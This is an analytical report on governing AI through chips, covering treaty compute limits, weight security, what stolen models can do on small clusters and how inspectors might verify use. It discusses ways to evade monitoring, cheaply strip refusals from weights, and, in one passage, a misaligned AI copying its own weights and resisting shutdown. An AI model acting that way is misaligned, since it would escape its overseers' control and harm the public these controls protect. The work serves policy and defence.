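# What control of AI chips cannot stop: stolen models, cheaper training and existing hardware

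## What are AI's physical chokepoints, and why would governance fall back on them?

Compute governance is the attempt to steer artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling the hardware it needs. Most of what goes into an AI system is information, which anyone with access can copy, but the hardware is physical, and someone has to manufacture, ship, house and power it.

The AI models behind today's chatbots consist of weights, which are numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. A model has hundreds of billions of them, sometimes trillions. In training, developers start with random weights and feed the model enormous amounts of text and other data, while a program adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question or write software. Fine-tuning is further training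 on a small dataset to change what an existing model does. A hospital can fine-tune a general model on medical notes, and someone else can fine-tune the same model until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Either would need a copy of the weights and some chips, but not the original developer's help.

Compute is the amount of calculation all this takes. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so 10²⁴ FLOP is a one followed by 24 zeros, and 10²⁵ is ten times as much. AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of these operations in parallel. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), and developers wire thousands of them together in data centres.

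### Why chips attract regulators

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the standard case for regulating AI through its chips. The technical inputs to AI are data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms spread easily, as do trained models, because one party's copy takes nothing away from another's. Compute is easier to control, partly because few firms can make the chips. Large-scale AI work is also detectable, since it takes thousands of specialised chips in a building that draws a great deal of electricity. Access is excludable, because a supplier can decline to sell a chip and customs officers can stop it at a border. Compute is also quantifiable. A regulator who knows how many chips a company has, how fast they are and how long they ran can calculate the most training the company could have done, without seeing its code.

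A physical chokepoint is a tangible input that few firms supply and that a government can count, locate or withhold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists three bottlenecks in chip production: the silicon wafers for the processor, advanced packaging, and high-bandwidth memory. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity for the most advanced wafers and essentially controls the packaging. The memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Data centres and their electricity supply are weaker chokepoints because many firms can build them, but big ones are hard to hide.

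Governments already use some of this leverage. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms for such rules and found that the EU, US and British approaches all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them.

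The argument's own proponents list its weak spots. Sastry and colleagues name progress in algorithms and hardware, the incentive to evade controls, and dangerous specialised models that need little compute. A rule about large clusters would never have covered such models. Ansari adds that the approach depends on chip-making staying concentrated, and China is spending heavily to end that concentration. Ansari also cites a blunter sceptic, Mueller, who argues that AI compute is just distributed computing, so governing it would mean controlling computing in general. That objection is stronger against rules on small clusters than against rules on sites with 100,000 chips.

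### What a break-in defeats and what it leaves standing

Much of AI governance, both existing and proposed, depends on computer systems. Developers use access controls to keep their model weights secret, cloud providers log what their customers run, and regulators might one day be able to remotely disable chips held by people who shouldn't have them. These measures would be unreliable if capable attackers could get into any of these systems.

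Secrecy of model weights is the first control to fail, and it cannot be restored. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and no later improvement in security can recover the copy. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that ordinary training spreads many copies of the weights across many chips and saves intermediate versions. Even an honest developer who deletes a model therefore cannot prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

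Software logs are little more reliable, because an intruder who controls the machine that writes a log also controls what goes into it. A remote switch can fail if the chip's holder blocks the signal or if an attacker sends it to someone else's chips.

An intruder who edits a chip registry does not move the chips, so inspectors can count them again. They can also measure a factory's wafer output and a data centre's floor space and power draw, and a disconnected cable carries no data whatever the software reports. A breach-resistant regime is one whose enforcement relies on physical facts like these, so it still works when attackers can break into the computers involved. After a breach, the regulator has lost some records and has to measure again. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it may be easy to verify that a data centre is secure enough to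 prevent chip theft, but harder to verify the much higher level of security that weights require. It also describes power accounting, in which inspectors compare the electricity the declared chips should draw with the actual draw to find undeclared chips.

Physical evidence is coarse, though. Power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation or a financial model, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection would raise a false alarm. Software that sorts workloads by their power, network and chip-use patterns has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but only where operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Meters and cameras are also small computers, so a state that expects breaches has to install and check its own. Inspections need to be a surprise. *Basic Problems With the Chip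 Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a post by a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that a chip-tracking bill before the US Congress would accept "periodic" audits, with nothing to stop a site from moving incriminating hardware out before the auditors arrive.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the best overview of the options. It describes six largely independent layers of verification for rules on large-scale computing (thousands of chips over months). One layer uses security features inside the chips. Two use external devices, one tapping the network cables between chips and the other measuring quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Operators could probably get around the technical layers until research on them has advanced a good deal. The human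 layers could start with little preparation, but their strength depends on how many accomplices a cheating state needs and how well those accomplices lie.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, reaches a compatible conclusion from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It finds that states cannot today verify rules about what data centres compute, but could perhaps do so after about five years of serious effort. For now, the part of governance that would still work after a model is stolen can establish roughly how many chips a site holds and whether they are on, but much less about what they are doing.

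### Controls built into the chip

On-chip controls fall in between, because the chip is a physical object but the control is circuitry or code held by the party it is meant to restrain. Engineers have proposed chips that count their own operations, report their location, or stop working unless a regulator renews a cryptographic licence.

Ansari sorts the threats to on-chip controls by attacker. Commercial firms would mostly look for software flaws, which signed code and secure start-up procedures can address. Well-funded criminal or private groups could physically attack single chips, for instance by disturbing their voltage during a licence check. States could open chips and edit their circuits, but this does not scale to thousands of chips. They would do better to plant a backdoor during design or manufacture, so that every chip in a production run contains it. Ansari concludes that the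 realistic goal is to make tampering detectable rather than impossible. An attack should leave marks that an inspector can find, so on-chip controls would still depend on inspections.

On-chip metering would also take years to put in place. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development, followed by four more years before enough of the new chips are in use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that data-centre chips without such features will stay in operation for a substantial transition period.

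Location checks are closer to use. *Tracking AI Chips* (Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, September 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), assesses them as a tool against smuggling. The leading method times signals between a chip and trusted servers. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Feldgoise told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that only this method and physical inspection met all of the team's criteria, and that other methods fell short on security. The team still found significant shortcomings in the timing method and wants inspectors to follow up on the leads it produces.

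### A regime with numbers

The most detailed proposal for governing AI through its hardware comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. A year later, Barnett, of the same institute, condensed it into a short list of elements. No state has adopted the proposal, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist. It is still a useful test of what hardware controls can achieve, because it is strict and specific, and milder controls would very likely fail to stop anything that it could not.

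The proposed treaty begins with a ban on all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit its code and data beforehand and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. A tighter ban, at 10²³ FLOP, covers further training of models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. Scher and colleagues added it because, by mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of these have public weights. The treaty cannot stop people from using those models, but it might stop them from making large changes to them. The limits are deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit for new models. Scher and colleagues would have preferred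 to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they used compute as a proxy.

Next, states would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites open to inspection. Nvidia's H100 is a data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The rule would also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of total chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. To stop owners from splitting a cluster on paper, chips would count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work on the same task, or share a connection faster than 25 gigabits per second.

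The compute limits and the cluster limit fit together by simple arithmetic. One H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in a low-precision format, and Scher and colleagues assume that training uses half of that. Sixteen chips then manage about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. Dividing each limit by that speed gives the time a small cluster would need to reach it:

| Limit in the draft treaty | What applies above it | Time on 16 H100s |
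| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²² FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | 7.3 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on further training of older models | about 10 weeks |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all training | 2 years |

Scher and colleagues give the first and last of these times and argue that two years is impractical enough to deter people. The middle one, which comes from the same division, is less reassuring, because someone with a cluster small enough that the treaty does not require declaring it could break the ban on modifying older models in a few months.

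A lower cluster limit would help, but inspectors would have to find the clusters. The drafters estimate that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are uncertain about sites with 1,000 and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They set the limit at 16 partly because anything lower looked increasingly infeasible. An unmonitored cluster could be a legal one under the limit or a larger one that inspectors missed.

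Researchers disagree about whether controls need to cover existing chips at all. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that covering newly made chips is enough, because the ungoverned share of the world's compute will shrink as new hardware spreads. Scher and colleagues respond to this line of reasoning that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share. Their argument is stronger for a rule meant to prevent even one prohibited training run, because adding compute elsewhere does not slow down a hidden cluster.

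Tracking production is the easier half of the hardware problem. Monitors would follow each new AI chip from the fabrication of its processor and memory, through packaging and assembly, to installation in a declared site. Production would stop wherever they could not track it. Sales to states outside the treaty would be refused by default. The supply chain helps because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced chips require.

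The treaty also restricts research, because better methods reduce the compute a model needs and would undermine the limits. The restrictions cover research into more efficient training of general-purpose models, training spread across many small sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Applied work such as medical diagnosis stays legal. To check compliance, states would interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, with a core that probably numbers in the hundreds.

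These measures have to hold between rivals, so the last element is mutual verification. Inspectors get continuous access to declared sites, backed by cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and reruns of declared computations. Some of the checks are crude. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so a site with only slow cables is in effect limited to inference. If inspectors cannot tell what a site is doing, the operator must power off the chips and let the inspectors confirm that they stay off. Barnett treats switching off or physically disconnecting chips as the last resort, since it also ends their useful work. He cites the START treaties as a precedent for such intrusive inspection, since under them the United States and the Soviet Union accepted monitoring of each other's nuclear sites.

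A break-in would weaken some of these elements more than others. Gathering chips, tracking production and disconnecting hardware act on physical objects. The FLOP limits are more exposed because someone has to read code and data inside a declared site to tell a permitted run from a forbidden one. The research restrictions depend on people keeping quiet, and a written training method is as easy to copy as a set of weights.

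### Training is large, running is small

The regime supervises training and leaves the use of existing models mostly alone. This division is possible because training a model takes far more GPUs than running it. Barnett writes that a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at a given time, may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train and then run on a single cluster of a few GPUs.

Training a model takes far more compute than running it for a single user because training involves far more text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, and inference takes about two operations per weight for each token the model reads or writes. Training on ten trillion tokens therefore uses as much compute as writing thirty trillion, which would take about 950 years at a thousand tokens per second. Finishing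 the training in months requires an enormous cluster, but a single user needs only a small fraction of it. Fine-tuning also needs little compute, typically less than 1% of what the original training used, according to Ansari.

Frontier training requires big clusters, which inspectors can find, so regulators have an advantage as long as no dangerous model exists. Once one does, the advantage shifts to whoever holds a copy, because running a model takes a much smaller cluster, which inspectors may miss. Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open models, which their developers publish for anyone to download, take up about one terabyte. That fits within the 1,280 gigabytes of memory that the draft treaty allows an undeclared cluster. Scher and colleagues set this limit to hinder training across many small sites, but it does not stop inference at a single site.

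So the regime has to act before a dangerous model exists. Barnett wants to prevent not only models that could cause a catastrophe directly, but also those that could substantially help to build such a model and those that someone could modify into either kind. If one appears, governments would have to supervise inference too, even on clusters of a few chips, which he thinks may be prohibitively difficult. The treaty allows inference on the judgment that existing models are not yet dangerous in this sense, which Scher and colleagues made in August 2025 and Barnett repeated in 2026. Of the regime's premises, this is the most likely to become outdated, and Barnett himself warns that companies are racing to automate AI research.

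The regime leaves three gaps. Someone who steals or downloads the weights of a finished model doesn't have to do the training that the regime forbids. As training needs less compute, more capability falls under the 10²⁴ limit each year, and eventually within reach of 16 chips. And chips sold before tracking began may already be in unregistered locations, some of them smuggled there. These untracked chips also become more useful as training needs less compute. Barnett rates each way of losing control by how hard it would be to reverse. He calls finding missing hardware "difficult", and undoing the release of a dangerous model or the spread of a better training method "almost impossible".

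## What can be done with stolen model weights on modest hardware?

What a thief can do with a stolen model depends on how much hardware it takes to run the model and to change it.

### How well do developers protect their weights?

The usual scale for the security of weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research institute RAND. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024) explains each level by the attackers it should stop. SL1 is the basic protection that most companies have against random attacks by individuals. SL2 should stop opportunistic crime such as ransomware and mass phishing. SL3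 should stop skilled groups without state backing, such as Lapsus$, which got into Nvidia by tricking people and took source code and employee passwords. SL4 should withstand most state operations of moderate size, including those of a leading power that has more important targets. SL5 is for a company that a leading power has made a priority target.

Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security until 2022, guessed in early 2024 that most AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. Fifteen months later, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of an industry task force on SL5, gave much the same estimate in the talk *Security*, saying that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, a few had perhaps started on parts of SL4, and some were well below that. Both estimates are informal, because companies do not publish their level.

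Probably no one has reached SL5 since. Ladish reported RAND's view that the research needed could take up to five years, and guessed that SL5 might cost a third of an AI company's budget, which would put a careful company behind its competitors. Thiergart's task force was aiming to make SL5 possible by about 2028. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out requirements for withstanding the world's most capable cyber powers, came out only in 2026. Thiergart also listed as an open question whether a company could still run its models for customers at SL5.

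An intrusion in autumn 2026 shows how uneven a company's defences can be. Cathedral, a security start-up, announced in October that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) reported in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents got in through other vendors' sales, human resources and IT software, under a programme in which Anthropic lets outsiders test its defences. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed limited access but said the agents never reached source code or weights. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off their access the same day. The two companies still disagree about how serious the breach was.

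This is weak evidence about the weights themselves, because companies keep them mostly in data centres, away from their sales software, although Thiergart said in 2025 that some researchers' laptops still held copies. It is a better guide to how a patient attacker might begin. Ladish describes how Chinese hackers stole designs for the F-35 fighter by first breaking into less secure contractors and then working their way inward. A state could do the same with an AI company's suppliers, and would not announce the theft.

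Model weights have some protection because their size makes them slow to copy. One terabyte takes a little over two hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second, but nearly 12 days at one megabyte per second. A developer that tightly limits the rate at which data can leave its data centre therefore has a good chance of noticing a theft in progress. Compression shortens these times, and an insider who carries the weights out on a storage drive avoids the network transfer altogether. Training methods lack this protection, since some can be explained in a short conversation, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes.

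Theft is also unnecessary when the developer publishes the weights. In *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist use of AI, Hadley (2026) writes that a developer can update, restrict or withdraw a closed model and see who uses it for what, but cannot recall a published one, which anyone with enough hardware can run, adapt and pass on. The same is true of a stolen model once the thief has it, so experience with published models is the best available guide to what a thief could do.

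### How much memory does a large model need?

Chips can run a model at a useful speed only if all its weights fit in memory that they can read quickly, so the hardware needed depends first on the model's size in bytes. Developers commonly train with 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, but a finished model can run with fewer. Rounding the weights to fewer bits, called quantisation, reduces accuracy, usually very little at 8 bits and somewhat more at 4. A model with one trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, 1 terabyte at 8 bits and half a terabyte at 4.

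A standard H100 server has eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes in total. That is enough to hold the 4-bit version and leave 140 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. The 8-bit version needs a server with newer chips, such as eight of Nvidia's H200s, which have 1,128 gigabytes in total. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would not require either server to be in a declared site, because both are below its limit of 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 gigabytes.

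Models of this size are already public. The model card for *Kimi K2.5*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists one trillion weights, of which only 32 billion are active at a time. In this "mixture of experts" design, most layers contain 384 separate blocks of weights, called experts. The model uses eight of them for each token, selected for that token, plus one that it always uses. All trillion weights have to be in memory because the next token may need different experts, but the chips calculate with only about 3% of them per token. This suits a thief with few chips, since memory is easier to get than computing speed.

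Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, is harder to run on modest hardware. Forkast, a news site, reported that it has 2.8 trillion weights and that the download is about 1.56 terabytes, or roughly 4.5 bits per weight. That exceeds the treaty's limit on chip memory, so an undeclared cluster could not legally hold the published version in its chips. Someone could compress it below 3.7 bits per weight and lose more accuracy, or keep part of it in ordinary server memory, which the limit does not cover, and accept much slower output. A memory limit therefore restricts the largest models somewhat. It would restrict more of them if frontier models kept growing, but it becomes less effective as smaller models reach the same ability.

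### What does it cost to change a model?

Fine-tuning all of a model's weights needs far more memory than running it. In a common setup, the cluster holds about 16 bytes for every weight: two for the weight itself, two for the direction in which to adjust it, four for a more precise copy, and eight for two running averages that steady the adjustments. A model with a trillion weights would therefore need 16 terabytes, enough to fill 200 H100s before counting memory for the training text. That is over 12 times the treaty's limit, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors would find a cluster in that size range.

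Most people who adapt a large model freeze its original weights and train small add-on matrices beside them, which costs less than training all the weights. A matrix is a table of numbers, and a model's weights are stored in many large ones. In a network with Kimi K2.5's dimensions, a typical expert matrix would have 7,168 rows and 2,048 columns, or about 14.7 million weights. The add-on could be a pair of thin matrices, one of 7,168 by 16 and the other of 16 by 2,048. Multiplying them gives a matrix of the same shape as the original, and the model adds the two together. Training adjusts only the numbers in the thin pair, about 147,000 of them, or 1% as many as in the full matrix.

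Giving every matrix in a trillion-weight model an add-on of this size would mean training about ten billion numbers. At 16 bytes each, they would take 160 gigabytes, on top of 500 gigabytes for the frozen weights at 4 bits each. Add-ons on only some of the matrices would take less.

| Task with a trillion-weight model | Memory for weights and training state | H100s needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running it at 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 7 |
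| Running it at 8 bits | 1 TB | 13 |
| Training add-ons over 4-bit weights | 0.66 TB | 9 |
| Fine-tuning every weight | 16 TB | 200 |

Only the last of these needs a cluster that its owner would have to declare under the treaty. The saving comes from using a thin pair of matrices, which can represent only fairly simple changes to the large one. The method works well for changing how a model behaves, but less well for teaching it a large new body of knowledge.

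The difference in compute is even greater. Adapting a model with 32 billion active weights on 100 million tokens of text, the equivalent of several hundred long books, takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP (6 operations per active weight per token × 32 billion × 100 million). This estimate is on the high side, because with frozen weights the number of operations is nearer four than six. Moonshot reported training Kimi K2, the model on which K2.5 builds, on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the same formula, that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 155,000 times as much. For DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active weights and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the figure that Scher and colleagues use.

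At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, eight H100s would finish the adaptation in 40 minutes. Fine-tuning such a model on a single server is inefficient, but even at a tenth of that speed it would take less than seven hours. The treaty's lowest limit, 10²² FLOP, is about 500 times the compute this adaptation needs. Anyone with a copy of the model could train it on about 50 billion more tokens under that limit without having to tell anyone. Any compute limit low enough to cover this adaptation would also cover ordinary fine-tuning, since a hospital that adapts a model to its medical notes uses the same amount of compute.

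### What can adaptation change?

Some changes to a model take little computing power, but not all do. It helps to consider removing refusals, adding a specialist skill and increasing general ability separately.

Removing refusals is the cheapest change to make to a stolen model, because the dangerous ability is already in the weights. Developers train a model to decline certain requests, and this changes how it responds far more than what it knows. Ladish's organisation, Palisade Research, stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Closed models are also protected by filters that run on the developer's servers and block dangerous exchanges, but a thief who takes only the weights can run the model without them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that open-weight models also largely lack such safeguards once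 people run them on their own machines.

Some models have few effective safeguards to remove. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), tested Kimi K3 on hacking tasks and found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting them. They tested the closed American models with their outer safeguards switched off, roughly as a thief would have them. K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. A thief who stole one of those two would therefore have a considerably better model for such attacks than K3, whose weights are published. However, the simulated network had no active defenders and was built with a path for the attacker, so these rates would be lower against a well-run company.

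Teaching a stolen model a specialist skill takes more work because good training material is hard to find. The compute needed is still small, and 50 billion tokens would cover most specialities many times over. Training a model to work with a particular company's software requires examples of that software, and probably an expert to judge whether the answers are right. For dangerous subjects, much of the useful material is practical experience that nobody has written down. A group that already has such data and expertise will get more from a stolen model than one that relies on the model to supply them.

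Making a stolen model broadly better takes a training run similar in size to the original, and 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take 16 H100s about six years. A tenth of that would still take seven months and would break the treaty's 10²³ limit on further training of existing models. A thief with a small cluster therefore gets the model roughly as it was when stolen, without its refusals, and falls further behind the frontier as others improve their models. The thief can still get more from the same weights by connecting the model to software tools or letting it reason for longer before it answers. Barnett treats longer reasoning as a separate route to dangerous abilities that limits on training do not cover, but adds that it may need so much compute that only large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching, could supply it.

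### Harms that need only small models

Many harmful uses of AI do not need a stolen frontier model. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a position paper by a RAND researcher, estimates the hardware needed for campaigns of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. Puri based the size of each campaign on real cases, such as a disinformation campaign of 50,000 to 100,000 posts around Brexit. He broke each campaign down into pieces of text, images and audio, measured how much computation a chip needed to generate each piece, and varied the assumptions in repeated simulations. All the models he used had fewer than 30 billion weights.

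Most of the simulated campaigns could run on a single Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, or on an Apple desktop processor. US export controls cover neither. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, were enough for every campaign, even at the highest estimates.

Puri then made the same measurements for ordinary work: object recognition for self-driving cars, protein structure prediction, transcription of customer calls, spam detection and the training of a recommendation system. Each needed more compute than any of the harmful campaigns. One biomedical experiment used enough compute to generate hundreds of millions of fake images or other items. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore stop this legitimate work too.

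Puri concedes that nobody has fully shown that models this small can carry out the campaigns successfully, although he cites an experiment in which a model with seven billion weights was more politically persuasive than a human control group. The draft treaty is also not meant to prevent fraud or disinformation, and its drafters would accept that people can run a small model on a laptop. The study matters more as a warning about what would happen if a model with 30 billion weights became able to do something catastrophic. Hardware controls would then face the same overlap with ordinary work, at much higher stakes.

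Compute limits still help against some threats, as Puri also says. Mass surveillance and swarms of autonomous drones become more dangerous as they grow, and expanding them takes more chips. But designing a pathogen might take very little compute, and one success may be enough.

### Can developers build safeguards into the weights?

If a thief can undo a model's refusals, developers can instead keep the model from learning dangerous material in the first place. They can filter the training data, for example by removing papers on how to make pathogens more transmissible. Any stolen copy of the model will then lack that knowledge too. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested this with models of 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on filtered data. The filtering did no visible damage to the models' other abilities. The models also resisted attempts to put the knowledge back, including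 further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.

Filtering is harder to undo than safeguards that can be removed for a few hundred dollars, but the compute needed is not much of an obstacle. Training a model with 32 billion active weights on 300 million tokens would take eight H100s about two hours at the speed assumed above. The protection comes from the attacker having to find the text to train on, which should stop many amateurs but probably not a state with its own biological laboratories. O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool, so filtering protects best where the information is hard to obtain elsewhere.

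Filtering training data also works better against some dangers than others. A developer can leave out most of the riskiest details of virology and still sell a useful assistant. It cannot do the same with hacking, because finding a software flaw takes the same knowledge whether the goal is to exploit it or fix it. The ability to do AI research is even harder to remove, because it consists mostly of programming and mathematics, the skills customers pay for.

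In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates attacks by fine-tuning a copy of the model to remove a safeguard, then adjusts the original so that the attack works less well. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) reported that safeguards of this kind survived hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues (2024) tested such defences again and broke them with fairly small changes to the attack. The basic problem is that the developer has to anticipate the attack, while the holder of the weights can privately try as many attacks as the hardware allows and keep whichever works.

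Both methods are worthwhile because they make it harder for people with little skill or money to misuse a stolen model. But they do little to stop a thief who wants the model's general ability, which the developer has good reason to preserve.

### What can't a few chips do?

A small cluster can run only a few copies of a model, and runs them slowly. Suppose an eight-chip server handles 1,000 tokens per second in total, a cautious assumption for a model like Kimi K2.5. It could then run 50 AI agents at 20 tokens per second each. A company or state with 100,000 chips could run 12,500 such servers, enough for 625,000 agents using the same model.

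CAISI's test allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on the simulated network. At 1,000 tokens per second, a small group would need 28 hours for one attempt of that length and 12 days for ten. If one in ten succeeds, as with Kimi K3, the group could break into a weakly defended network every couple of weeks. That would be a serious nuisance, but the group could not attack thousands of companies at the same time. It would be similarly slow at any task that requires the model to try and test many possibilities, such as searching all widely used software for flaws.

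AI research is the most important example, because a stolen model that could speed it up might help its new owner build a better model. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post that Banerjee describes as hastily written, argues that a thief would gain little by selling access to the model, since the original developer has more chips and lower costs. Another state might pay more than $100 million for a copy, but a model already on the market is worth less if published models are only a few months behind. The most valuable target is a model that the developer uses internally and has not released. Banerjee gives the hypothetical example of a model that makes AI research five times as fast, which a rival state could steal to speed up its own research by the same factor.

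A state can use a stolen model to automate AI research because it has enough chips to run both the model and the experiments. Researchers, human or artificial, have to train many trial models to find out which ideas work. A group with 16 chips would have to divide them between the AI that proposes ideas and the training runs that test them. Barnett is more worried about small clusters, because he thinks models able to automate AI research could rapidly improve methods through inference alone. That seems possible for ideas that a model can check by reasoning or with tiny experiments. But the shortage of chips would hold a small group back when ideas have to be tested at scale, and it is an open question how many of the important ideas need such tests.

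In a 2026 position paper on open-weight models, Anthropic is also most concerned about states, specifically authoritarian governments that use powerful AI for their armies, surveillance and repression. It ranks the misuse of models for cyberattacks or biological attacks second. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies in question, so it has a commercial interest in this ranking. The arithmetic supports the ranking for harms that grow with the number of copies of a model, but not for an attack that needs to succeed only once.

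If the hardware regime keeps large clusters in declared sites, it can stop a small group from running a stolen model on a large scale, and inspectors might notice if a state began to do so. It cannot stop someone with one server from using the model occasionally.

A model could also steal its own weights. Banerjee lists a misaligned AI that copies itself to an unmonitored cluster, and Barnett discusses systems that could then acquire more chips and adapt to attempts to shut them down. Such a system would face the same limits on memory and speed, but it could keep spreading to new machines. A RAND study that Barnett cites considered shutting down the internet or disabling electronics on the ground with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Barnett doubts that even these measures would be enough, partly because some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

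### Why would inspectors have to watch inference?

Deleting a stolen or dangerous model would be the simplest remedy, but no one can verify it. A drive with a terabyte of weights fits in a pocket, draws no power and looks like any other drive, so the methods that work for chips, such as counting them and measuring their electricity use, would not detect it.

A developer could try to prove that no extra copies ever existed by keeping tamper-proof records from the start of training. Barnett points out that this might not work either. Chips leak information about their calculations through physical signals such as power use, and researchers have recovered neural network weights from such signals. The developer could do this more easily than any outsider because the chips are in its own building. Surveillance that begins when a model proves dangerous may also come too late, because someone could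 already have copied the weights. If the thief has shared the model with only a few people, the authorities might be able to stop it from spreading further, but they would find it very hard to confirm that they had.

Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to look for its use instead of its copies. Barnett describes two ways to do this at a data centre. Inspectors could look for prohibited work, such as developing biological weapons or doing AI research, or check that the chips run only approved models.

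The first requires a person or program to examine what users ask and what the model answers. That is a serious intrusion on privacy and would be hard to do reliably. A request to make a training program more efficient might come from an AI researcher or a student. An operator cooperating with the user could also hide the requests.

The second is less intrusive because it checks which model is running, not the content of conversations. The operator would commit to a particular set of weights and record the model's inputs and outputs. Inspectors would rerun a random sample of the work on their own machine with the approved weights and compare the results. The results would differ if the operator had used another model, or a version of the approved one altered to remove refusals. Chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so results may not match exactly even with the same weights, but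 Barnett cites work on verification by Karvonen and colleagues that allows for this. The records would also have to account for nearly everything the chips could have done in that time. Otherwise an operator could run an approved model for the inspectors and a prohibited one during unrecorded hours.

All this assumes that the inspectors know where the chips are. To prevent people from running a dangerous trillion-weight model at 4 bits, inspectors would need to monitor every group of seven or more H100s, and any other group of chips with half a terabyte of combined memory. Seven H100s is less than half the treaty's limit, which its drafters already saw little room to lower. Monitoring is hopeless for smaller models, because a model with 30 billion weights takes up only 15 gigabytes at 4 bits and fits in the memory of a good laptop.

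## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

The draft treaty sets its limits in FLOP, but developers get more capability out of each FLOP every year by improving model designs, training procedures and training text. Published estimates of the compute this saves range from less than 2× to about 60× a year. Some of that spread is uncertainty, but much of it exists because researchers use the same term for different quantities.

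### What the rate measures

A compute efficiency gain is the factor by which better methods or data cut the training compute needed for the same capability. If a developer trained a model with 10²⁴ FLOP last year and can now train an equally good one with 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, the gain is 4×. The developer could also use the full 10²⁴ FLOP again and get a model as good as last year's methods would have produced with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Researchers call that 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP the effective compute, which is the actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gain.

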